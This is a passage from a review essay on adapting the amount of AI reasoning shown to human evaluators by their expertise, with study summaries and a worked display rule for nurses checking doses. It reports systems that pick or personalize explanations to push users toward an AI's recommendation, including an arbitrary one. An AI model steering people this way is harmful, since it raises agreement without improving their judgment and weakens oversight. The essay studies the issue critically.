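The experimenter then switched off the AI, put a bug into everyone's program and gave them 30 minutes to repair it.

| Group (26 people each) | Time spent building | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88.4 min | 69.2% |
| AI, no explanation required | 48.2 min | 23.1% |
| AI, explanation required | 64.6 min | 61.5% |

Having to explain the code seems to have preserved most of the understanding that people got from writing it themselves, but it added about 16 minutes. Because the groups were small, the gap between the two AI groups could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. According to the paper, part of the benefit may have come from the interruption rather than the explaining.

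The programmers could see the code while they explained it, so this was not a fill-in display either. They also did not have to decide whether the AI's code was right. The outcome was whether they could later repair a program they had built, which is closer to learning than to judging an answer.

The required standard stayed the same, so the experiment did not test the paper's proposal to lower it as programmers improve. According to the paper, the requirement might only add effort for experts. But the paper also cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which AI help made correct answers 19 percentage points less likely on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants were skilled but could not tell beforehand which tasks were beyond it.

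Lee and colleagues' interviews with healthcare workers suggest that a display has to suit more than the evaluator's expertise. Some of the workers wanted to know which alternatives the system had considered and why it had not chosen them, which is more than a shortened trace can offer. One doctor said that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she learned to use them only after developing her own judgment elsewhere.

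Bank staff had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A banker with 20 years' experience may not need the system's reasoning steps to judge a decision, but still needs them to tell a customer what to change. A display rule based only on expertise would hide those steps. These are needs that staff reported, not measured gains in accuracy.

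### A complete rule for the dose display

None of these proposals specifies when the display should change, which a complete rule must do. A rule for the nurse could switch between two displays. In the full display, the nurse enters the strength of the syrup and then sees all of the model's steps. The short display shows the inputs and the answer on one line, with the steps a click away. Both show the prescription and a photograph of the label.

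Two skill levels are enough to begin with, since a short test cannot reliably sort people into more. The system keeps an estimate, p, of the probability that the nurse is skilled at finding mistakes in this kind of calculation.

| Situation | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A nurse is new | Shows the full display, unless she catches all six seeded errors in a 12-answer test |
| p rises above 0.9 | Switches to the short display |
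| p falls below 2/3 | Returns to the full display |
| The drug, unit or label format is unfamiliar, or the AI model is new | Shows the full display, whatever p is |
| The nurse asks for the steps | Opens them at once and leaves p unchanged |

The thresholds are illustrative, and a designer would have to set them from measurements of how accurately people judge with each display.

**Starting level.** The system starts at p = 0.5 and updates the estimate after each seeded error. It is easiest to do this with odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

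new odds = old odds × (chance that a skilled nurse would do this ÷ chance that an unskilled nurse would)

Suppose skilled nurses catch 90 percent of seeded errors and unskilled nurses catch 50 percent. Each catch multiplies the odds that a nurse is skilled by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each miss multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. A nurse who catches all six errors in the test reaches p = 0.97 and starts with the short display. One who catches five reaches p = 0.79 and starts with the full display.

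About 53 percent of skilled nurses would meet this strict standard, as would fewer than 2 percent of unskilled ones. The other skilled nurses would have to qualify for the short display during their work. The main argument for showing more reasoning at the start is that, in the invented example of novices and experts, mistaking a novice for an expert did twice as much damage as the opposite mistake. The teaching trials also began with a complete example.

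Only a first attempt should count as evidence for changing how much reasoning an evaluator sees. Programmers who had to explain the AI's code needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass, with hints after each failure, and in 62 percent of the rejected attempts they mostly repeated the prompt or the names in the code. Someone who passes on the third try has shown that they can respond to a hint, which is useful for learning but is little evidence that they would have noticed a mistake unaided.

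As in the 12-answer test, a catch should count only if the nurse identifies the wrong step or value. The system should also lower p, by the same formula, when she rejects a correct answer. Once she has moved to the short display, she should stay there only if she catches errors seeded in that display.

The display rule should use separate thresholds for shortening the reasoning and for restoring it in full. In the same invented example, short reasoning raises expected accuracy only for someone who is more than two-thirds likely to be an expert, so 2/3 is a natural threshold for returning to the full display. Using it for leaving the full display as well could cause frequent switching. Suppose a nurse catches two errors, misses one, catches two more and misses another. The estimated probability that she is an expert goes from 0.5 to 0.64, 0.76, 0.39, 0.54, 0.68 and 0.30. With a single threshold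 at 2/3, her display would change four times in six errors, and she would have to keep adjusting to a new layout mostly because of chance.

With the higher threshold for moving to the short display, this nurse stays on the full one. A nurse who starts at 0.5 and catches four errors in a row reaches 0.91 and moves to the short display. One miss lowers her to 0.68, just above the lower threshold, and a second returns her to the full display. A thermostat works the same way when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The drawback is that some skilled nurses spend more time with a full display they no longer need.

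**Unfamiliar tasks.** A nurse who checks syrups reliably may never have checked an infusion that runs at a rate in millilitres per hour. The estimate of her reliability with syrups is a poor guide to how well she will check infusions. The consultants who did worse with AI help are a reason not to rely on skilled people to notice when a task is unfamiliar. The system can instead compare the drug, unit and label format with those in the nurse's earlier tests. The same caution applies when the AI model is new.

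Full reasoning could also lead someone to accept a wrong answer on a task they don't know, as the experiment with news headlines suggests, so the full display asks for the strength before it shows the model's steps. A nurse who can't supply it should be able to say so and pass the case to a colleague. If she had to guess, or saw the model's figure first, her answer would not be an independent check.

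Simkute cites research in which experts searched for information in their own order and felt restricted when a system prevented this. A nurse should therefore be able to override the display rule and open any step at any time. She may want to see every step so she can explain the dose to a parent, even if she doesn't need them all to judge the dose herself.

This freedom can't replace a good default. In the coding experiment, the six people who repaired the bug after unrestricted use of AI had asked it an average of 4.2 questions about how its code worked, compared with 0.4 for the 20 who failed. The six may have been better programmers, but most people in the group hardly asked for explanations.

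Opening the reasoning steps must not count against the nurse. In some of the workplaces that Lee and colleagues studied, people could follow the AI without comment but had to justify departing from it. If asking for more reasoning lowered the system's estimate of her expertise or appeared in a report to her manager, she would have a reason to accept the answer without reading the steps.

Requests to see less reasoning need a limit, because people who overrate their expertise will make them too. A nurse who finds the full display tedious could hide the model's steps whenever she likes, but she would still have to enter the strength from the label until p passes 0.9.

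## Whether tailored explanations have improved judgment in trials

Nobody seems to have tested a display rule like the one for the nurse. But several teams have built systems that vary their help by person or by question, and some of these have made people more accurate. Most of the systems adapt to something other than expertise, such as how sure the AI is, how well the person did on earlier questions, or how much they enjoy thinking hard.

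### Choosing explanations for each quiz player

*Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) describes a system, built before chatbots were common, that helped people play Quizbowl. This trivia game reveals each question word by word, starting with the most obscure clue. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer, but they get only one attempt.

An AI showed every player its current best guess. The system could add the AI's five likeliest answers, similar questions from its training data, highlights on important words, and a colour that turned red when the AI recommended interrupting. There were 20 possible combinations. For each new question, a selector predicted the player's score with each combination from the question, the AI's confidence, and the player's record of accuracy and speed. It usually chose the combination that seemed best based on these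 predictions, but sometimes tried others to gather data on them.

Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each, and 20 trivia enthusiasts played 144 in a tournament. In both groups, players with selected explanations scored higher on average than players with any other display. With these explanations, the enthusiasts also beat the AI playing alone, while the crowdworkers only matched it and did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every explanation at once.

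The samples are small. An even split of the crowdworkers across the five versions of the game would put four people in each. The score also mixes accuracy with speed, since a right answer counts for 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. A player who answered halfway through every question and was right half the time would average 0.15, three times the score of someone who waited until the end and was always right. The scores therefore don't show whether players got better at rejecting the AI's wrong guesses.

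It is also unclear whether the gain came from tailoring. By the end of the tournament, the selector ranked highlights first, then similar questions, then alternative answers, which is the order of usefulness an earlier study found for players in general. So the gain may have come from a display that would work well for all players. The experiment can't rule this out, because its only fixed displays were every explanation, no explanation, and the colour alone.

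The selector needed about 60 questions to settle on that order, as many as each crowdworker answered in total. It also never learned from novices and experts together, so we don't know whether it would have chosen different explanations for each group. Feng and Boyd-Graber say they could not run that experiment because Quizbowl is too hard for crowdworkers without help, especially in direct competition.

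### Steering people towards a recommendation

The Quizbowl selector was designed to raise players' scores. *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) presents X-Selector, which instead picks the explanations predicted to bring a user's decision closest to the AI's recommendation.

Participants traded one Japanese company's shares for 60 simulated days, starting with three million yen of play money. Each day they entered an order, saw an AI's price forecast with some explanations, and could then change the order. The forecast gave the chances that the price would rise by more than 2 percent, fall by more than 2 percent, or do neither. For each outcome, the system had two sentences of argument and an image marking the relevant parts of the price chart. It could show or hide each of these nine items, so there were 2⁹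 = 512 possible combinations.

X-Selector predicted how each combination would change the participant's order. It based its predictions on the date, the forecast, the participant's first order and their returns so far. It had no measure of expertise. The researchers tested it in one period when the forecasts were good and another when they were no better than chance.

| | Forecast right 75.0% of the time | Forecast right 33.3% of the time |
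|---|---|---|
| More profitable fixed display | Explanations for the likeliest outcome only | All nine explanations |
| Participants with X-Selector | 39 | 35 |
| Result with X-Selector | Better than either fixed display | Worse than all nine; about the same as the likeliest outcome only |

Even with the poor forecasts, people using X-Selector did better than people who saw the forecast without explanations or had no AI help. Fukuchi and Yamada attribute X-Selector's weaker result to its recommendations, which depended on the forecasts.

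The evidence for X-Selector's good result is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers tested X-Selector after the other displays and compared its users with the earlier participants, instead of randomly assigning people to X-Selector or another display. They also trained the model that predicted users' orders on people's trades from the same 60 days, which would be impossible in a real market. Even so, its predictions correlated with actual changes at only 0.43.

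There is a more general objection to a system like this: it could raise agreement with the AI without improving anyone's judgment. By the earlier formula for tasks with two possible answers, if the AI is right on a share q of the items and a display makes people accept s percentage points more of its answers, whether right or wrong, then

change in accuracy = s × (2q − 1)

If evaluators accept both right and wrong AI answers ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by five points when the AI is right 75 percent of the time, but falls by 3.3 points when it is right a third of the time. The evaluators are equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones in both cases, and the gain lasts only as long as the AI stays reliable. A trial shows better judgment only if acceptance of right answers rises by more than acceptance of wrong ones.

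X-Selector's results roughly fit this objection, since its advantage over the fixed displays disappeared when the forecasts were poor. They don't prove it, because the experiment measured profit and the paper doesn't report how often people followed right and wrong forecasts.

### Personal arguments for an arbitrary recommendation

An experiment on investment advice shows more clearly that personalization by itself can increase agreement. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The researchers chose companies for which no ranking was clearly correct. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned by rotation.

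For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their job, age and income. It also matched its style to the personality of half of the participants, chosen independently of the first half. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies.

People who heard arguments about their own circumstances changed their ranking more often than the others did (59.2 percent against 35.0 percent) and moved further towards the chatbot's ranking. Because the chatbot's ranking was arbitrary, moving towards it could not have been an improvement on average. They also reported being more influenced (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but rated the chatbot's ranking about as correct as the others did (5.42 against 5.38). Matching the style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions.

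The researchers also compared the 152 people who called themselves beginners or intermediates with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less experienced group changed their rankings more often (52.0 against 38.6 percent), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither form of personalization interacted reliably with expertise, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that personalized arguments work differently on novices and experts. With only 88 people in the smaller group, however, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

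The chatbot did not adapt to expertise, so the study did not test the tailored display. It still suggests a risk in rewriting an explanation for each reader, because people may find the new version more persuasive even when it contains no new evidence. Removing steps from an existing trace probably carries less of this risk because it adds no appeals to the reader's own life.

### Training a system on accuracy instead of agreement

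A system can also learn from whether people's decisions turn out to be right. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on decisions about prescribing exercise. They first recorded 142 people making such decisions with four types of AI assistance, chosen at random. One type gave an explanation without a recommendation, and another gave help only on request.

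A reinforcement-learning program then used these records to learn a policy, a rule for choosing the type of assistance for each decision. The policy took into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how willing someone is to do demanding mental work when it isn't required.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants helped by the policy trained for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than participants with any other type of support. This held for people with high and low need for cognition. The researchers also report that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone (complementarity). Always following the AI would only have matched its accuracy, so these participants must have used some of their own judgment.

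This is the best evidence that adapting AI help can improve judgment, but it is much weaker evidence for adapting that help to the person. The policy could have raised accuracy just by withholding advice when the AI's confidence was low, which might help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues cite two earlier systems, by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues, that also show AI advice only when it is predicted to help, and both teams reported complementarity too. Deciding whether to show advice is a different problem from deciding how many steps of reasoning to show with it.

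The researchers also trained policies to improve learning, which they measured with questions after the task. These policies chose different help from the policies trained for accuracy, but they produced significantly more learning only in the first experiment, and only among people with low need for cognition. This is direct evidence that the best help for judging an answer may differ from the best help for learning.

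People with low need for cognition also rarely asked for help when it was available only on request, so they might rarely open the steps behind the nurse's short display, even when they need them.

Need for cognition may not be a reliable basis for tailoring explanations, though. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which people who scored high on this trait made better decisions and gained more from explanations without a recommendation. But Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with high and low need for cognition. Their 288 participants each judged eight loan applications, with no AI help, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation.

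Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition matters less on more complex tasks. They still recommend tailoring explanations to personality, which their results on this trait don't support. Their experiment didn't tailor explanations, so it can't show whether tailoring would have helped. Need for cognition also differs from expertise, since a novice may enjoy working through a long argument that an accountant has no patience for.

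### Learning about each person from scratch

The policies above relied on records from earlier participants. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a system called Modiste that starts with no information about a new user. After each decision, it checks whether the user was right and updates its estimate of how well that user does with each form of support.

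One version of Modiste looks up the most similar questions the person has already answered. Suppose someone got three of five similar maths questions wrong when working alone, but only one of five wrong when shown a language model's answer. Modiste would then tend to show the model's answer for the next such question. It also somewhat favours forms of support it has rarely tried, in case they work better.

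Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In one, participants named animals in pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with the consensus of several human annotators. In the other, they answered questions in four subjects, including biology and US foreign policy, with or without a language model's answers. The researchers conclude that personal policies are useful in practice when people benefit from access to support. In simulations where tailoring could not help, Modiste did as well as the best single form of support.

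They also compared it with a population-wide policy, which gave everyone the form of support that most of ten learned policies would have chosen for that question. Any trial of tailoring should include this comparison, because it separates the benefit of tailoring support to the question from the benefit of tailoring it to the person. The two are easy to confuse in the picture task because the best support depended largely on the animal. The researchers had corrupted some images to give each form of support different strengths, so that the model was good at deer and cats and the annotators at horses and frogs.

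Modiste's approach would be slow to choose between two displays of the same reasoning trace, because the difference in accuracy is likely to be small. In the invented example of novices and experts, an expert is right 84 percent of the time with short reasoning and 80 percent with full reasoning. One expert would have to make about 740 judgments with each display before this four-point gap was twice its standard error. A system that chooses how much reasoning to show would therefore need to learn mostly from other people with similar test scores.

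Like the display rule for the nurse, Modiste can also learn only from answers that someone has checked.

### An assistant that adapted to expertise

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* reports the closest test of tailoring to expertise, a pilot study of the customer-data assistant that gives novices detailed directions and experts short, technical answers. Sixteen users were given two sets of eight certification questions, with ten minutes for each set. They had the tailored assistant for one set and the ordinary assistant for the other, in an order decided by coin toss. Three experts finished without using the assistant, so the researchers analysed the other 13.

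| Average score on questions where people used the assistant | Ordinary assistant | Tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The trial provides very little evidence because it had only thirteen participants, each of whom answered at most eight questions with each version. Chance alone would move individual scores a great deal. If every answer had an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the standard error of the overall difference would be about seven points. The observed gain of 3.9 points would be consistent with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 17.

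The results for the three groups are even less certain. The intermediates' fall of 5.0 points amounts to fewer than two answers among the four of them, the experts' rise of 5.9 points to fewer than two, and the novices' rise of 6.8 points to fewer than three. These changes are too small to show that tailoring helps novices and experts but harms intermediates.

The overall scores also don't match the group scores if each person counts equally. Weighting the groups by size gives 57.3 and 60.2 percent, a gain of 2.9 points rather than 3.9. Perhaps the paper's overall figures give more weight to people who used the assistant more often. People also chose when to use it, so the two scores cover different selections of questions.

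The pilot provides even less evidence about how people handle wrong answers. Before the study, one researcher tried the questions with the ordinary assistant and removed any they could not answer correctly with its help. This made the assistant less likely to make mistakes during the study, and the scores don't separate its right responses from its wrong ones. The paper reports that experts were more likely to recognize and ignore the assistant's fabrications, while other users often missed them.

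The tailored assistant changed how people reached their answers. They said it gave them the answer directly for 23.1 percent of the questions on which they used it, compared with 47.3 percent for the ordinary assistant. They worked out the answer from its response more often (34.6 against 18.2 percent), which the paper suggests may be a sign of deeper thinking. But they also guessed more often (42.3 against 34.5 percent), so the tailored responses may simply have been less direct.

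Participants had the same time limit with both versions, so the pilot could not show whether tailoring saved time. They felt slightly less time pressure with the tailored assistant but reported more mental demand and frustration. The paper suggests that the tailored assistant's responses to novices were too long for a timed test and took longer to arrive. Four of the novices later compared pairs of responses without a time limit and found the tailored one more helpful in 78.6 percent of comparisons, probably 11 of only 14. This result measures preference rather than accuracy.

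### Reasoning traces and measured expertise

No published trial seems to have adapted the length of a language model's reasoning trace to an evaluator's measured expertise, though new studies appear so often that one could easily have gone unnoticed. The customer-data pilot comes close, but it inferred expertise from people's roles and experience instead of testing them, and it changed the assistant's answers rather than the number of reasoning steps shown.

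*ExPerT* estimates expertise for each query, but it also rewrites the explanation. In one set of examples, about how a computer schedules tasks, it gives intermediate users reasoning they can apply to other systems instead of the steps of a single run. That might help someone learn about scheduling, but an evaluator checking that run would need the steps.

The trials that showed people reasoning traces did not tailor them. Schröppel gave everyone in a group the same format, as did Palod and colleagues, whose three formats were bare answers, summaries and full traces from DeepSeek R1. A trial of tailoring could reuse Palod and colleagues' materials, but it would need a test of expertise and participants with a wider range of skill.

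## How a shortened display can hide the faulty step

The most serious objection to tailoring the display to expertise is that it shows the least reasoning to the people who are best at finding mistakes in it. A novice might see the line where the model misread a label and miss the mistake, while an expert who would have caught it sees only the answer.

Defenders of short displays can reply that experts don't need every step. Experts can often infer a missing step, and research on expertise reversal suggests that unnecessary text distracts them. An expert could find more mistakes by reading three steps attentively than by skimming twelve.

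Experiments could settle this. The objection holds if the shortened display hides many faulty steps and experts rarely detect them from the answer, while the reply holds if experts find clearly more of the errors that stay visible or can still find the hidden ones. No published study seems to have measured this in experts checking AI reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from students and online participants.

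### When shortening loses more errors than it saves

Suppose an expert finds 70 percent of the errors in full traces. In short traces, she finds 80 percent of the errors that are still visible, because she has less to read. When the display hides the faulty step, she has a 30 percent chance of finding the error from the answer alone. She also opens the hidden steps 20 percent of the time, and then finds 80 percent of the errors in them. (All these figures are invented.) Her chance of finding an error in a hidden step is therefore

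0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.40

Let q be the chance that the faulty step is hidden. Then

detection = 0.80 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.80 − 0.40q

This equals 0.70, her result with the full trace, when q is 0.25. If the display hides more than a quarter of the faulty steps, she misses more errors than she would with the full trace.

| Share of faulty steps hidden (q) | Errors found if she never opens hidden steps | If she opens them 20% of the time | If she opens them 50% of the time |
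|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 61.3% |

If every step were equally likely to be wrong, a display that cut ten steps to four would hide 60 percent of the faulty ones, and the expert would find only 56 percent of errors. A system can safely hide half of the steps only if those steps contain less than a quarter of the errors.

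The calculation also assumes that she opens hidden steps at random. But she will probably open them when the answer looks odd, and she would have rejected many of those answers anyway. If she opens steps only for answers she would have rejected, opening them adds nothing, and the break-even point falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

An expert's overall accuracy can rise even when she misses more of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10 of every 100 answers and q is 0.5. The expert catches six errors with the short display and seven with the full one. If the short display also cuts her wrongful rejections from 10 to 8 percent of the 90 right answers, she makes 11.2 mistakes per 100 answers instead of 12. The short display would still be the worse choice wherever a missed error does much more harm than a needless second check.

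### Locating an error with fewer steps

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Fifty people recruited through university classes each saw a problem in all six formats, some with a planted error. They said whether each version contained an error and, if so, in which step.

| Format | Noticed an error | Chose the right step, among those who chose one | Saw an error in a correct version | Preferred overall |
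|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22% |
| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 22% |
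| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 14% |

The gap between 95.5 and 60.0 percent suggests that people need to see the steps to find where an answer went wrong. But they noticed that something was wrong about equally often with either format, and noticing is enough for an evaluator who only has to accept or reject the answer. Locating the error matters more when someone has to repair the answer, or when a tester wants to know whether a rejection was a lucky guess.

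The design probably made errors easy to notice. Participants saw the same problem six times, with correct versions among the faulty ones, so they could find errors by comparing versions. Evaluators usually see only one version. The direct-answer format must also have included some written working, since participants could pick out a faulty step in it. The 25 of 26 result therefore doesn't show that people can find errors from an answer alone.

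Adding structure and text did not always help people find errors. People who saw a plan followed by a solution located errors no more often than people who saw the direct answer. People liked the formats that laid out a plan or broke the problem into smaller ones, but they also raised more false alarms with these formats than with plain steps. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the false-alarm rates differ by only three judgments.

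Lim and colleagues planted only two kinds of error, wrong calculations and wrong premises. For one of the three sets of problems, which tested factual knowledge, they planted errors in only two of the six formats, so the mix of errors differed between formats. They asked participants about their experience with programming and AI but did not analyse the results by expertise, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have coped better than others with missing steps.

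### Keeping the evidence and dropping the verdict

A fact-checking study at Google DeepMind found that people can judge better when they see less of an AI's output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online participants judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI system had already checked each sentence by searching the web, selecting quotations as evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts or arrangements of this output, and a tenth saw none of it.

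The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 percent of the time. The table shows the share of participants' judgments that were correct. The 45 percent is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What participants saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
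| Nothing from the fact-checker | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing evidence without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict helped people when the fact-checker was right (p = 0.009) and did no significant harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided participants when they were wrong (p < 0.001). Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy.

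These results support hiding some text, but a short display usually keeps the model's conclusion and hides the material that an evaluator could check. The most successful display in this study hid the conclusion and kept that material. The nurse's full display does something similar by having the nurse give the strength before it shows the model's steps.

The result may not apply to every answer. Jain and colleagues deliberately chose sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI. On sentences where the fact-checker was confident, it was much more accurate than people, and some fuller displays did better than evidence alone. The researchers also classified cases by whether the final verdict was wrong, and a wrong verdict can follow from good quotations, so the study doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence. Participants also read a separate check on a sentence, whereas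 a reasoning trace comes from the model whose answer the evaluator has to judge.

A later round bears more directly on expertise because its participants were more practised. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer improved people's accuracy (p = 0.647), and a display that included reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores lowered it (p = 0.004). This looks like expertise reversal in judgment, and it is better evidence than the results from Palod and colleagues' small group of people who said they knew the answer.

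But the researchers compared rounds held at different times, not skilled and unskilled people in the same round, so the improvement may have come from practice or from weaker participants dropping out. The finding also supports hiding only verdicts and confidence scores from skilled people, since seeing evidence did them no detectable harm.

### Gaps are harder to notice than contradictions

An expert can reconstruct a missing step only if she realises she needs it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people notice gaps in reasoning that otherwise reads well. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that judgment. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to omit an important step,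 contradict itself or invent a detail.

Participants reported an error in 69.0 percent of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 percent of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the intact chains, so some of the reports for chains with an omission were probably false alarms. Participants agreed with the verdict almost as much when a step was missing as when the reasoning was intact (4.00 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale).

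Shortening a trace could turn an easily noticed error into one of these gaps. Suppose step 2 gives a medicine's strength as 24 mg/mL and step 5 uses 120. A reader who sees both steps can notice the conflict, but if the display hides either one, the remaining steps may seem consistent. The figures for omissions probably overstate the danger a little, because the participants' screens didn't indicate that a step was missing, whereas a collapsed display can mark the gap.

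Participants were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt". The odds fell by about 39 percent compared with a neutral tone, though participants' trust in the system did not change. Shortening a trace by cutting "perhaps" and "this assumes" could therefore make errors harder to find, even if every step is kept.

People who agreed with a verdict were also somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). Agreement may make people read less carefully, or people who notice an error may stop agreeing. The task was also unusual because it involved moral judgments, so participants had no reference answer to check against, whereas an expert reading a calculation can test whether the numbers fit.

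### When people skip the explanation

The full trace is a useful comparison only if people read it, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt that they do. Participants in the online study used data on university students to predict who would drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice.

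In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside an explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent did not follow the instruction. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. They also placed it in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice already matched the AI's suggestion. Across all cases, participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

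Evaluators may therefore give little scrutiny to a wrong answer that looks right, however much of the reasoning they see. If an expert's first impression matches the AI's mistake, she may skim a full trace and miss the faulty step, so shortening it would do less harm than the invented example suggests. But she is also unlikely to open hidden steps in those cases, so she can't be relied on to undo the shortening.

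Paying evaluators for accuracy may not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least 80 percent of sentences correctly. When the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate than unaided participants.

Written explanations also affected people differently depending on their experience with AI. The table covers cases where a suggestion with a written explanation contradicted the participant's first choice.

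| Participants | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience switched almost as readily to wrong suggestions as to right ones. Experienced people were more selective, but they missed about half the chances to correct their own mistakes. Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences between right and wrong suggestions for each group, and some of the percentages are based on few cases.

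Experience with AI is also different from expertise in the task. Participants' self-rated knowledge of the subject had no significant effect on how often they switched, and none of them worked in student support. A senior nurse may know a great deal about doses without knowing how fluently a language model can justify a wrong one. A system that gave her a short display because of her medical skill would not account for this, but showing her the whole trace might not protect her either.

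### Making a full trace easier to check

A designer can reduce the effort of reading without hiding any steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. One let readers move through the text a step at a time, another showed the reasoning as simple program code, and the third drew it as a graph of connected steps. All three put a summary of the problem beside the reasoning and gave each quantity one colour throughout.

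The 125 students in the analysis each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of the formats. They located the faulty step 66.1 percent of the time with ordinary text, 79.3 percent with the step-by-step display, 80.1 percent with code and 85.2 percent with the graph. Students did significantly better with all three interactive displays than with ordinary text. They seemed to work slightly faster with the graph (57.9 against 64.7 seconds per problem), but the difference was not significant.

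Overall accuracy is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, more than the 85.6 percent students averaged with the graph. The location figures are more useful, since a student couldn't locate an error just by being suspicious. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

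The results weaken the case for shortening because they suggest that layout can provide some of the benefit its defenders expect from removing text. It is unclear which feature helped, since the interactive displays differed from ordinary text in several ways. Some kinds of structure may not help. Schröppel's reorganised traces did not improve accuracy, and evaluators in Lim and colleagues' experiment were worse at locating errors with the plan format than with plain steps.

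### Safeguards and what they cost

A designer who still wants to shorten the display can add safeguards that make an error less likely to go unseen. None of these studies tested such safeguards on a shortened trace, so the support for them comes mainly from reasoning and arithmetic.

Every display level could show assumptions and unit conversions as well as the inputs, which the nurse's short display already keeps. An error in an assumption or conversion can spread through calculations that look correct. People's opinions about which steps matter are a poor guide. When Lim and colleagues asked participants to pick the step that led most directly to the answer, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

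Records of past errors would be a better guide, but someone has to find and label the faulty traces, and do so again when a new model makes different mistakes. The estimate may also be imprecise. Suppose the steps that a designer plans to hide contain 20 percent of errors. A sample of 200 faulty traces would typically give an estimate between about 15 and 25 percent, which barely distinguishes the true figure from the break-even point in the invented example. Even if the estimate is right, hiding those steps only raises the share of errors the expert finds from 70 to 72 percent.

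The answering model should not choose what to hide. If it has misread a label, it will probably not mark that line as doubtful and may leave it out of its summary. A fixed rule, such as "always show quantities taken from a document", avoids this problem but will miss errors nobody anticipated. A program can also check the text that is shown. Jain and colleagues used one to confirm that every quotation matched the search results word for word, though the AI still chose which quotations to show.

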